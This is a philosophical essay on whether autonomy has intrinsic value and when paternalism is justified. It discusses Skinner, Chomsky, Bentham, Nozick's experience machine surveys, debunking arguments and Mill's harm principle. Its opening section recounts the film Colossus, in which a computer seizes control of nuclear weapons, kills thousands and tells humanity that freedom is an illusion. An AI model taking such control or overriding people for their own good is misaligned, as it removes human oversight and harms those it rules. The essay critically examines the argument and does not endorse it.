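# Whether freedom, pride and choice matter in themselves, and when it is right to override what people want

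## The question and the terms it needs

Autonomy, or self-determination, means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. Most people agree that it matters, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, but it is far from obvious why it matters or how much weight it should carry against other things. These questions have practical consequences whenever someone proposes to override another person's choice for her own good. Governments make motorcyclists wear helmets and workers pay into pensions, and doctors sometimes keep a diagnosis from a patient. Whether such interference is right depends largely on what the person loses by it, and philosophers disagree widely about what that is.

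A speech in the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* gives an extreme answer, that she loses next to nothing. In the film, the American government gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, fires a missile when the two governments cut the link between them, and later addresses the world by radio and television. It announces that it has ended war and will end famine, overpopulation and disease, provided that people obey. It expects them to complain that they are losing their freedom, and replies, in the transcription in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, "Freedom is an illusion. All you lose is the emotion of pride." (Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *Colossus Forbin Project 1970* (2020) has "the emotional pride", which doesn't affect the argument.) Colossus adds that being dominated by a machine hurts human pride less than being dominated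 by other humans. It also predicts that its designer, Dr Charles Forbin, will come to love it. Pynadath, in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), lists that prediction as Colossus's one unreasonable claim.

Laid out as an argument, the speech has three steps:

1. Freedom is unreal, so nobody can lose it.
2. What people do lose under the computer's rule is only a feeling, their pride.
3. A ruler who makes people better off may therefore disregard the loss.

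Colossus never explicitly states the last step, but without it, the remarks about freedom and pride don't support the claim that people have no good reason to object. The argument is easy to dislike in the film because Colossus has just killed thousands of people to establish its control. The killings don't make the argument wrong, since a gentler ruler or a well-meaning doctor could use the same three steps without threatening anybody.

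### Three things called freedom

The word "freedom" in the speech could mean at least three things: free will, freedom of choice or autonomy. Free will is the control over one's acts that moral responsibility is said to need. A person has freedom of choice when her option set, the list of options open to her in a situation, has at least two entries. Exactly one of those options will come about. Autonomy concerns where her choices come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines freedom as the ability to act without constraint (and, on some accounts, with the resources to make one's desires effective), while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically hers.

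On most theories of autonomy, a person must be competent and her motives must be her own. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. On the most influential account of the second condition, from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a desire is a person's own when she endorses it on reflection, that is, when she wants to have it. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes does not meet this condition. He still has the option of leaving the packet in the shop, but he does not govern himself where smoking is concerned. By contrast, a woman who thinks hard, joins a strict religious order and from then on does as she is told has very few options left. Many philosophers would still count her as autonomous because she chose and endorses this life, though some insist that nobody who lives under another's command can be autonomous.

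Autonomy can also be defined modestly or ambitiously. Basic autonomy is the status of an ordinary responsible adult who can speak for herself, and any plausible theory has to grant it to most people. Ideal autonomy is a life wholly free of distorting influence, which may be beyond everyone. Joel Feinberg divided the word's meanings differently, into a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Someone can hold the rights while using the capacity poorly, and much of the argument about paternalism concerns people in that position.

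If free will is an illusion because every human act follows from causes the agent did not choose, it was equally an illusion before Colossus took over. Citizens of a democracy would lack free will as much as a tyrant's subjects do, so it cannot be the difference between them. On the day of the broadcast, people's option sets changed, and so did whose reasons would decide how they lived. Colossus itself relies on freedom of choice in the ordinary sense when it tells its audience "The choice is yours" and offers them obedience or death. A threat works by making one option worse, so it would be pointless to threaten people who had only one option.

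So doubting free will does not by itself mean doubting freedom of choice or autonomy, though autonomy is harder to separate from free will. Immanuel Kant used the word "autonomy" for the will's capacity to give itself the moral law independently of every outside influence, which requires a strong metaphysical freedom. Even the more modest, personal kind of autonomy faces what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of origins. A person may endorse her desires on reflection, but her upbringing and society shaped that reflection too, so it is hard to say where outside influence ends and her own judgment begins.

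The problem is real, and B. F. Skinner and the sceptics about free will argue it much more forcefully than Colossus does, but it does not prove what Colossus needs it to prove. If any outside influence destroys autonomy, then nobody has ever had any, and the word no longer distinguishes a woman who makes up her own mind from one whose doctor has drugged her. Plainly, that difference exists and people care about it. Personal autonomy is a matter of degree, and the useful question is which influences reduce it.

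Pride is distinct from all three freedoms. It is a person's sense of her own worth and standing, and it suffers when others overrule her or treat her as incapable. The hurt and the loss of control usually happen together, which is why Colossus can present one as the other. But a patient may feel humiliated by a brusque doctor who does everything she asks. Another patient may never find out that her doctor lied about her treatment, so her pride is intact even though the decision was not hers. If hurt pride is all that people lose, the second patient lost nothing when her doctor lied.

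### Value and welfare

Whether she lost something depends on what is valuable and in what way. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, as money is, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Something can have both kinds of value. Health, for example, might be good in itself and also useful for nearly everything else. So calling self-determination useful leaves open whether it also has intrinsic value.

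Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. The desire view is that it consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if informed. On an objective-list view, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common entries, and some philosophers add autonomy. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank in which a person floats while seeming to have a wonderful life, shows how far these views differ. A hedonist can find nothing wrong with life in the tank as long as the experiences are good enough. On the desire view, that life goes badly for someone who wanted to actually write a novel, and it lacks several of the goods on most objective lists.

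The views differ in the same way about the undiscovered lie. For a hedonist, the lie does not in itself harm the patient, because she feels no worse for it. On the desire view, it harms her if she wanted to decide for herself, even if she never learns that she did not. A defender of the informed version can reply that with better information she might have cared less about deciding. On an objective-list view, the answer depends on whether autonomy is on the list.

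Hedonism fits Colossus's argument less well than it may seem to, because feelings are the last thing a hedonist can dismiss. If welfare is made of feelings, then hurt pride reduces welfare by exactly as much as it hurts. Colossus partly concedes this when it says that its rule is "not as bad" for human pride as the alternative, which implies that it is bad to some degree.

"Disregard the loss", in the last step of the argument, can therefore mean two things. It may mean that the hurt counts in full but peace and plenty outweigh it, which requires only a large enough benefit. Or it may mean discounting, which is giving a preference less weight than its strength alone would give it, or none, because of its source or content. Discounting requires a reason why this wish, unlike the wish for food or company, should not count at full strength, and the speech does not give one.

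### Paternalism

When a ruler or a doctor acts on an argument like this one, it is usually called paternalism. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. He can interfere by leaving something undone, as when a doctor withholds information that the patient has a right to have. He can also act without her consent even if she has not refused, since she may have no idea that anything is happening.

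The conditions are meant to describe paternalism without condemning it, so two people can agree that an act is paternalistic and still disagree about whether it was right. Dworkin admits that the conditions leave some cases unclear. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, it is uncertain whether she has interfered with his liberty or autonomy. Motives can also be mixed, as when a law has one paternalistic purpose and several others.

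By this definition, much of what Colossus does is not paternalism. A ban on war mostly stops people from killing other people, and preventing harm to others is a different justification that is much easier to defend. Colossus blurs this distinction by declaring that man is "his own worst enemy", which treats humanity as a single person. Its treatment of Forbin is closer to paternalism. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, it draws up a daily schedule of meals and exercise for him while he sleeps. Even then, Colossus may not be acting for his good, because it wants him to supervise the building of its successors and has its own reasons for keeping him fit.

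Philosophers divide paternalism into soft and hard. Soft paternalism permits interference with a choice only if the choice is not properly voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop him even then.

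A separate distinction, in Dworkin's terms, is between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects only the means people choose to their own ends, while a strong paternalist also overrides ends she thinks are mistaken. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

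### The refused operation

A smaller case isolates the question better than one about nuclear weapons. A competent adult refuses an operation that her doctor has good reason to think would make her life better, probably by sparing her years of pain. She understands the diagnosis, the odds and what she is likely to lose by refusing. She is not depressed or under pressure from anyone, and nobody else will suffer from her decision.

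The doctor can keep trying to persuade her with honest reasons without interfering. He could also choose his words more cunningly. People are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though the information is the same, and people dispute whether it is legitimate to exploit this. He overrides her refusal if he operates anyway, by sedating her or lying about what the procedure is. Her option set then has one entry. All three of Dworkin's conditions hold, and the paternalism is hard because she is neither ignorant nor confused, so a soft paternalist would have no grounds to intervene. It is also strong paternalism if the doctor objects that she cares too little about the pain-free years.

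The doctor has good reason to think the operation would make her better off, but he may be wrong. His evidence presumably comes from patients who agreed to the operation, and being forced to have it is a different experience. If a person's good consists of things like health, long life and the absence of depression, whether a forced operation improves her life is an empirical question. But if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, her good includes being respected as an independent agent or having the right to decide for herself, the answer depends partly on how much those things are worth, which medical evidence can't settle.

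There are four positions on what the doctor would take from her by operating. The first is that her wish to decide is only a feeling, which he may discount if the operation will do her good. The second is that self-determination matters as a means. People who run their own lives usually end up better off, and her refusal deserves respect to the extent that this is true of her. The third is that choosing for herself is part of a good life, so she loses something if the operation is forced on her, even if it succeeds and she never resents it, though a large enough benefit might make up for the loss. The fourth is that self-determination gives her authority over the decision, so even a doctor who knew for certain that she was making a mistake would have no right to override her for her own good.

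## The view that freedom is an illusion or only a feeling

A doctor who wants to override his patient's refusal of an operation could argue, with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that she was never governing herself, because her upbringing and circumstances produced the refusal. He could argue, with the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that only her experiences affect how well her life goes, and that the operation will improve them. Or he could borrow an argument that Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used against other moral intuitions, and say that evolution and upbringing gave her the wish to decide for herself, for reasons unrelated to whether doing so is valuable. These arguments need separate tests, because Bentham could be right about happiness even if Skinner is wrong about human behaviour.

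### Skinner's case for control

Skinner was a behaviourist, so he explained what people do by their surroundings and history and left out thoughts and feelings. His main tool was reinforcement, in which a consequence makes the behaviour leading to it more likely, as food does for a hungry animal. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, applied this idea to whole societies. He used "autonomous man" to name the inner person who, as most of us imagine it, decides what the outer person does. Skinner thought people credit autonomous man with whatever they can't yet explain, so autonomous man loses his functions one by one as psychologists find causes in the environment. He treated dignity similarly. Chomsky (1971), a critic of Skinner, quotes him in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* as claiming that we are likely to admire behaviour more as we understand it less. If so, a full explanation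 of a heroic act would leave us little to admire.

Skinner's argument that leaving people alone doesn't free them bears most directly on paternalism. A teacher who only selects what the class will read has still exerted control, though it may be hard to detect. A child who no longer needs to be told that it is time for school has come under the control of the clock. Skinner argues that mild approval and disapproval from the people around us can control us as effectively as a police state does.

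If that is right, nobody can offer the patient freedom from control. She can only exchange designed controls for accidental ones, which can be harmful. Skinner points out that the natural consequences of what people do can teach them superstitions, draw them into increasing danger and keep them working uselessly to exhaustion. He says that defenders of freedom accept advice, guidance and persuasion because these methods are weak, and that they block a more effective technology of behaviour by ignoring the other controls already at work.

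Skinner's argument is much better than Colossus's. He wanted to replace punishment with reward wherever possible, and he thought that the people who design the controls should live under them. His argument also lets the doctor ask his patient why her refusal should prevail over his wish for her to be well. The refusal may come from a frightening story she heard as a child, or from the manner of a surgeon she disliked. The question is hard to answer because she didn't choose either influence, and neither had much to do with her good.

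### Chomsky's reply

Noam Chomsky, a linguist, replied that the science behind Skinner's claims did not exist. In the laboratory, a reinforcer has to follow the behaviour it strengthens, but when Skinner calls a fascinating hobby reinforcing, he just means that people enjoy it. Chomsky argues that Skinner's claims about human life are false if "reinforcement" keeps its technical meaning, and that otherwise they are ordinary remarks expressed in laboratory terms.

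Chomsky's best example is persuasion, which Skinner describes as pointing to stimuli that go with good consequences. Chomsky says that if that were all, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in random order. A rational person checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and Skinner has no way of describing what she is checking. Changing what people say also doesn't amount to changing their opinions, although Skinner suggests it does. A torturer can make someone repeat that the earth stands still without convincing him of it.

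Most psychologists have since gone back to studying what happens inside people's heads, so Chomsky largely won this part of the dispute. But the doctor can ask the patient the same hard question without relying on behaviourism, by saying that her genes, brain chemistry and past experience together determine what she decides.

Chomsky also answers this by arguing that no conclusion about how to treat people follows from a theory of what causes their behaviour. Suppose people by nature want freely undertaken work and want technocrats to leave them alone. A designer of cultures could use whatever behavioural technology exists to give them that. Whether he should depends on his aims, and Skinner's aim, the survival of the culture, is a value he could not have derived from experiments on reinforcement.

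This is an example of David Hume's point that factual premises alone cannot establish what ought to be done. To get from "every decision has causes" to "experts may take over people's decisions", Skinner needs another premise, perhaps that it doesn't matter how a decision comes about so long as the results are good. Anyone who values autonomy for its own sake will reject that premise, and determinism does not support it.

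Chomsky overreaches with one of his examples against Skinner. He describes a well-run concentration camp in which inmates spy on one another and, knowing about the gas ovens, never misbehave. He says it would be close to ideal by Skinner's standards, because the guards would never have to punish anyone. But Skinner counts a threat as aversive, so he can object to the camp's constant terror. A less lurid example is a stronger objection to Skinner. A university could promote only academics who say what the designers of the culture approve of. It would punish nobody, but dissenters would stay in junior posts. On Chomsky's reading, Skinner has no objection to this, although it clearly restricts freedom of speech.

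Skinner is still right that influence is everywhere, and that someone who declines to influence people leaves them to other influences. But influences differ, and he mentions one important difference himself. He writes that a person who cannot see what somebody is doing to change his mind "cannot escape or counterattack". A doctor who argues with his patient gives her reasons that she can examine and reject, but if he sedates her, she has nothing to examine. Both the argument and the sedative cause what happens next, but only the argument makes the outcome depend on what she thinks.

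### Choosing in a world of causes

Philosophers who accept that every decision has causes can therefore still value choice, and most do. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true and earlier causes fix everything that happens. On a typical account, a person acts freely when she acts on her own reasons and would respond to better ones. The patient who weighs the odds and refuses can meet this condition, but someone who refuses under hypnosis doesn't.

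Even if earlier causes fixed the patient's refusal long ago, her thinking was still one of the causes of it. Had she reasoned differently, she might have agreed to the operation, and if the doctor bypasses her reasoning, something else will settle the matter. Someone who concludes that her thinking made no difference is confusing determinism with fatalism, the view that the same thing will happen whatever anyone decides. A determinist can distinguish a decision that comes from her reasoning from one that bypasses it, and can care which occurs.

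Some philosophers think compatibilists require too little for free will. Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), argues that nobody has the kind of control needed to truly deserve praise or blame. He imagines a man called Plum who commits a murder while neuroscientists manipulate his thinking from moment to moment. In a second version, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life and then leave him alone. In a third, a strict community trains him to think as he does, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Most people excuse Plum in the first version. Pereboom finds no difference between one version and the next that would make Plum deserve blame, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum doesn't deserve it either.

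This argument treats a manipulated man and an ordinary one as alike only in what they deserve, so it doesn't help Skinner. Pereboom doesn't infer that manipulating people is harmless, and he thinks that people without free will can still deliberate, act on reasons, love one another and pursue projects that give their lives meaning. His scepticism does threaten part of what people are proud of, since they may have to stop thinking that they ultimately deserve credit for what they achieve. It doesn't undermine the patient's complaint, however. She said only that the decision should rest on her reasons, which a sceptic about free will can also want, and never claimed to deserve credit for refusing.

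### Bentham's happy machines

A hedonist can accept that choosing is real and that some ways of influencing people bypass it, and still ask why this matters if those people are happy.

Bentham raised the question in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a set of letters written in 1787. He proposed a circular building with cells around the edge and an inspector in the middle, arranged so that the people in the cells could never tell whether the inspector was watching. Bentham thought first of prisons, but in Letter XXI he turns to schools and considers watching the pupils at every moment, including during meals, games and sleep.

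Bentham anticipates several objections. Constant pressure might stunt a child's mind as tight bandages stunt a limb. Children would no longer learn from their quarrels with one another. The spirit of a free citizen might give way to the discipline of a soldier or the austerity of a monk, and the school might end up making machines that look like men. Bentham answers that these doubts are "mighty fine" but beside the point, because what matters is whether the discipline would increase or diminish happiness. People may call the pupils soldiers or monks, he says, or "call them machines: so they were but happy ones, I should not care."

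The preface describes this letter as a sort of *jeu d'esprit*, or piece of wit, and soon after the remark Bentham jokes about schools that could raise children to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. So the remark is hardly his considered theory of education. But it states the hedonist's position exactly, and that position is stronger than it sounds. Someone who complains that the pupils would be machines has to explain why that would be bad *for them*. Bentham would also object if they were bored, frightened or dull, because then they wouldn't be happy. But pupils who were happy all their lives would never feel that anything was missing.

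This helps the doctor less than he might expect. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham lists what determines the weight of a pleasure or pain, including how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how many people it affects. The list doesn't include whether the feeling has a respectable origin. An hour of humiliation therefore counts as much as an equally unpleasant hour of toothache, and if the doctor is a hedonist, he has to count his patient's humiliation in full.

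Suppose the operation would spare the patient 1,000 hours of pain, but forcing it on her would cause anger and fear as bad as 300 hours of that pain. A hedonist who considered only her would operate. But suppose she would also avoid doctors afterwards, and an untreated illness would later cause her suffering as bad as another 900 hours of that pain. The total harm would then be 1,200 hours, and he should not operate. He also has to count the fear of other patients who hear what happened to her.

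Even so, the hedonist counts only the patient's distress, not the loss of control she is distressed about. If the doctor can hide what he did, the patient feels no anger or fear about it, so a hedonist has a reason to prefer a secret override to an open one. Changing the patient so that she no longer minded would also remove the distress. Bentham himself warns that anyone who founds such a school needs to be "very sure of the master", since the master will shape the boys' minds completely. That is a practical worry about bad masters, and a hedonist has no further objection if the master is good.

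### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine, a tank that simulates a wonderful life, tests whether a happy life could lack anything that matters to the person living it. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer you a place in the tank for the rest of your life. Once inside, you won't remember entering. Everyone else has the same offer, so you don't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

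The machine bears on freedom because it separates the feeling of running one's life from actually running it. In later versions, people are told explicitly that inside the machine they will still feel as if they are making autonomous decisions, but won't really do the things they seem to do. If only the feeling matters, people in the machine lose nothing by no longer running their own lives.

People's refusal to enter the experience machine doesn't prove that hedonism is false, since people can value something that has no value. Philosophers therefore usually treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. In the version Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give in *Freebie Problem*, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Only a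 small further step is needed to conclude that reality is in fact good for people. Many philosophers have found this argument decisive. According to the encyclopedia, Dan Weijers found 28 scholars who wrote that the machine refutes hedonism, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) still presents it as an argument against the theory.

The main rival explanation for refusing Nozick's machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who read his story think they live in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have. To separate the two motives, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked American students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. According to figures in The Chronicle of Higher Education, 46% of those told nothing about their real lives preferred to stay in the machine,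 compared with 87% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people's reaction to Nozick's story is no evidence that they value reality. De Brigard (2025) still defends that conclusion in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, citing risk aversion as a further cause of the reaction.

The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that each version went to only 24 students, so the 46% who stayed were 11 people. With a sample that small, the true share among similar students could easily be anything from under a third to nearly two-thirds. The prison version, the only one whose result the encyclopedia reports, shows mainly that people don't want to go to prison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*,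 points out that de Brigard's design reverses the bias without removing it, because the machine is now the status quo. About half the students in the neutral version chose to leave for a reality they knew nothing about, which, if anything, suggests that reality did matter to them.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether. He began with Nozick's original 1974 wording, and Rowland reports that 16% of the 79 people who answered it would enter the machine. About a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers were no better at following the instructions in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and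 39% of the laypeople.

Weijers's final version concerns a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. He had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Now he has to settle in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of the 82 people asked said the machine would be best for Boris himself.

That is 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's wording, after rounding. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality. So status quo bias may explain as little as 12 points of the shift, or 24 if choosing for somebody else also removes the bias. The bias does affect people's answers, but it can't by itself explain why most people refuse Nozick's machine.

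Boris's choice isn't a clean test of hedonism either, because the machine offers him a far more enjoyable life. Someone could think that reality is good in itself and also that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them for Boris. Seventy-three (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

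A hedonist should say that two equally happy lives are equally good, but Rowland's form had no box for that answer. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, since Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought so would also have split about evenly between the boxes. A better objection is what Weijers and others call the freebie problem. If choosing reality means giving up no happiness, even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer raise a different doubt about such comparisons. Real achievements help other people and simulated ones don't, so we may prefer the real life because it is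 morally better and wrongly conclude that it is better for the person who lives it.

More recent surveys have found more people willing to enter. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans a tidied version of the original question, in which they chose for themselves, and 42% said that accepting the machine would be best for them. He told another group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them accepted. Real relationships apparently account for much of what people want from reality. A hedonist can also explain the higher figure, since life would be lonely once everybody you love had gone. But loneliness can't explain why 58% of the first group refused, because they knew that the machine would give them enjoyable company, in the form of enhanced versions of their favourite people.

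Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive ways of getting the same pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, 29% of their subjects would enter the machine, while 53% would take a pill that improved their experiences. The pill changes how people feel about the world without replacing it, so the gap is consistent with people caring about contact with reality. It is also consistent with people simply disliking the idea of spending their lives wired to a machine.

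Given these studies, the experience machine is no longer a refutation of hedonism, but it is still moderate evidence against it. People's answers depend heavily on the wording, and Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario neither refutes nor supports theories on which only experience matters. Still, if hedonism were true and people could see that it was, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine whenever it offered much more pleasure. In the less biased versions, roughly a third to three-fifths of people did not choose it.

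The evidence about freedom is weaker. A person who enters the machine gives up real friends, knowledge, achievements and choices, and none of these surveys separates the choices from the rest. They also all concern whether somebody should accept the machine, and a person who would gladly accept could still object if her doctor put her in one without asking because he thought it best.

### Debunking the wish for freedom

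When de Brigard attributes refusals to status quo bias, he is making a small debunking argument, which uses the cause of an intuition to undermine it as evidence. Singer and Greene have used the same strategy more ambitiously. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's brain-imaging studies suggested that emotion plays a larger part in the judgement about pushing. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer proposed that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to killing at close quarters because they could kill no other way. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses a modern method or one available a million years ago, so we shouldn't trust an intuition that depends on this.

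A similar argument about freedom might start from the fact that humans descend from primates that competed for rank. An animal that hated being dominated would have kept more food and mates, and left more offspring, whether or not domination was bad in any further sense. Families and schools then taught children to prize liberty, often because it suited a political cause. People with this history would feel that they must run their own lives even if doing so had no value, so the feeling is not evidence that it has value.

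According to Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), a debunking argument must show that a certain process explains why people hold a belief and that this process isn't sensitive to whether the belief is true. For freedom, the evolutionary explanation is plausible but speculative. Even if it is correct, it would undermine only the belief that self-determination is valuable in itself. Being overruled would hurt as much as before, and a hedonist would still have to count that. On the desire view, a wish counts because the person has it, and nobody disregards hunger just because it evolved. So on either view, the doctor would still have to give his patient's wish some weight even if the debunking argument succeeded. The argument would threaten only the view that self-determination is good for people, or gives them authority, whatever they feel or want.

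It is also unclear whether the argument succeeds against them. Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), objects that the scientific evidence contributes very little to it. Singer and Greene need the premise that certain features of a case, such as whether the killer uses his hands, are morally irrelevant, and they get it from ordinary moral reflection. Many people accept that premise in the trolley case. The corresponding premise about freedom is that it makes no difference in itself whether a person runs her life or somebody else does. Accepting this already concedes that freedom doesn't matter in itself, and the history of primates gives no reason to accept it.

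The argument may also prove too much, because natural selection explains why animals seek pleasure and avoid pain at least as well as it explains why they resent being dominated. If an evolutionary origin discredits the value of freedom, it seems to discredit the value of pleasure too, and then the doctor has no welfare left to promote. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argues that evolution has shaped our values so thoroughly that, if there were truths about value independent of what anyone cares about, our finding them would be a remarkable coincidence. She applies this to the badness of pain as well. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing matters. On that view, a patient who still cares about governing herself after careful reflection has as good a basis for it as anyone has for caring about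 anything.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to protect welfare from this argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They say that natural selection would favour concern for one's relatives and allies, so it can't easily explain the principle that everybody's good matters equally. They think we grasp that principle by reason. To defend the value of pleasure, they appeal to our experience of it as good. This appeal has some force, because it's much harder to doubt that agony is bad while suffering it than to doubt that freedom is good. But experience of pleasure can show at most that pleasure is good, and a hedonist who denies that freedom is good in itself must also show that nothing but pleasure is.

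Another version of the evolutionary story makes the wish for freedom look more reasonable. Those who dominate others usually do it for their own benefit, taking their food or labour. Hatred of being dominated may have evolved because losing control tended to mean losing other good things as well. If so, people who resisted being ruled were responding to a real danger, even if freedom had no value of its own.

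## The view that freedom is a means to welfare, and the case for coercion built on it

Even someone who thinks freedom has no value of its own has a reason to protect it if people who lose control of their lives tend to lose other good things too. John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of that reason in *On Liberty* (1859). Like Bentham, Mill was a utilitarian, and he said he would not appeal to any abstract right independent of utility. His conclusion still forbids a doctor to override a patient's refusal of an operation.

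That conclusion, which philosophers now call the harm principle, is that society may force an adult to do something, or stop her from doing it, only to prevent harm to others. Her own good "is not a sufficient warrant". The principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, but people may still argue with her, plead with her or avoid her. Not every harm to others justifies force. Someone who wins a competitive exam disappoints everyone she beats, and Mill thinks society should allow this.

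### Mill's case for leaving people alone

Mill thinks that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A doctor knows how many patients survive an operation, but his patient knows better than he does how much she dreads hospitals, how well she bears pain and what she would miss while she recovered. Mill adds that anyone who overrules her must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be wrong and, even if right, may not fit her.

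She also has the most at stake, since other people have only a slight interest in how her life goes unless they are strongly attached to her. The argument is weaker within families, because a devoted husband may care about her life as much as she does and know nearly as much about it. It is strongest against officials who will never meet her.

Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in private life is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. A majority is often right about how people should treat one another, because its members are judging their own interests. But when they decide how somebody else should live, they are at best guessing what is good for her, and Mill thinks that very often they consider only what they themselves would dislike. Force can also backfire. Mill blames the fashion for coarse behaviour under Charles II on the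 Puritans' earlier attempt to impose their morals on everyone.

Freedom also improves people's judgement. Mill compares the mind to a muscle, which grows stronger only with use. Someone who does a thing merely because others do it gets no practice in noticing what matters, weighing evidence or sticking to a decision. Other people benefit from freedom too, because they can watch different "experiments of living" and copy the ones that succeed. This is a good reason to let people make mistakes they can recover from, but a much weaker reason to let them make fatal ones, since only others can then learn from the mistake.

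These arguments justify freedom only for people who benefit from it, and somebody has to decide who they are. Mill limited his principle to adults in what he called civilised communities. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it improved them, because liberty could do people no good until they were capable of learning from free discussion. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and was confident that he could tell which societies had reached that stage.

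### The bridge and the slave contract

Mill would allow others to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. He says that liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the harm is only possible, not certain, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. In that case others may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

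Mill treats poisons similarly. The law may require a warning label, because any buyer would want to know that what he has bought is poisonous. It shouldn't require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always make it expensive, and sometimes impossible, to buy poison for a legitimate use.

Mill also approves of the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Normally, a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable, and sticking with it is further evidence. A slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence of either. The contract also destroys the liberty that gave others a reason not to interfere, and Mill denies that a man can claim to be "free not to be free".

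Neither exception helps the doctor. His patient already knows the risks, so he has nothing to warn her about. Her refusal is also unlike a slave contract, because she can change her mind next week as long as her condition doesn't worsen, whereas nobody can undo the operation. Mill would let the doctor keep arguing with her for as long as she would listen, but would not let him operate.

### A presumption or a prohibition

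The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in his 1972 essay *Paternalism* that Mill's appeal to consequences can't support an absolute ban on paternalism. Mill heavily qualified his advice on other subjects. For example, he believed that people generally understand their own business better than the government does, but he discussed "very large and conspicuous exceptions". Dworkin asks why the ban on paternalism should have none. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, had already objected that nobody had proved that adults know and pursue their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them.

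Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors override refusals whenever they feel sure they are right. Of every 100 operations they force on people, 40 gain the patient the equivalent of one good year, and 60 lose her the same amount. Patients lose 20 more years than they gain, so the hospital would do better to forbid forced operations. But suppose that for one kind of operation the doctors are right 90 times in 100. Forcing 100 of those would gain patients 80 years, so allowing force only for that kind would be better than either a general permission or a general ban.

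Mill could reply that doctors won't be able to tell when interference would help, or that a permission for one operation will soon spread to others. If nobody can pick out the cases where interference would help, someone who judges rules by their results should prefer a rule against trying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But Mill would have to show this for each kind of case. Otherwise, his arguments establish only a presumption against interference, which Dworkin thinks is fairly weak, given plausible assumptions about human psychology.

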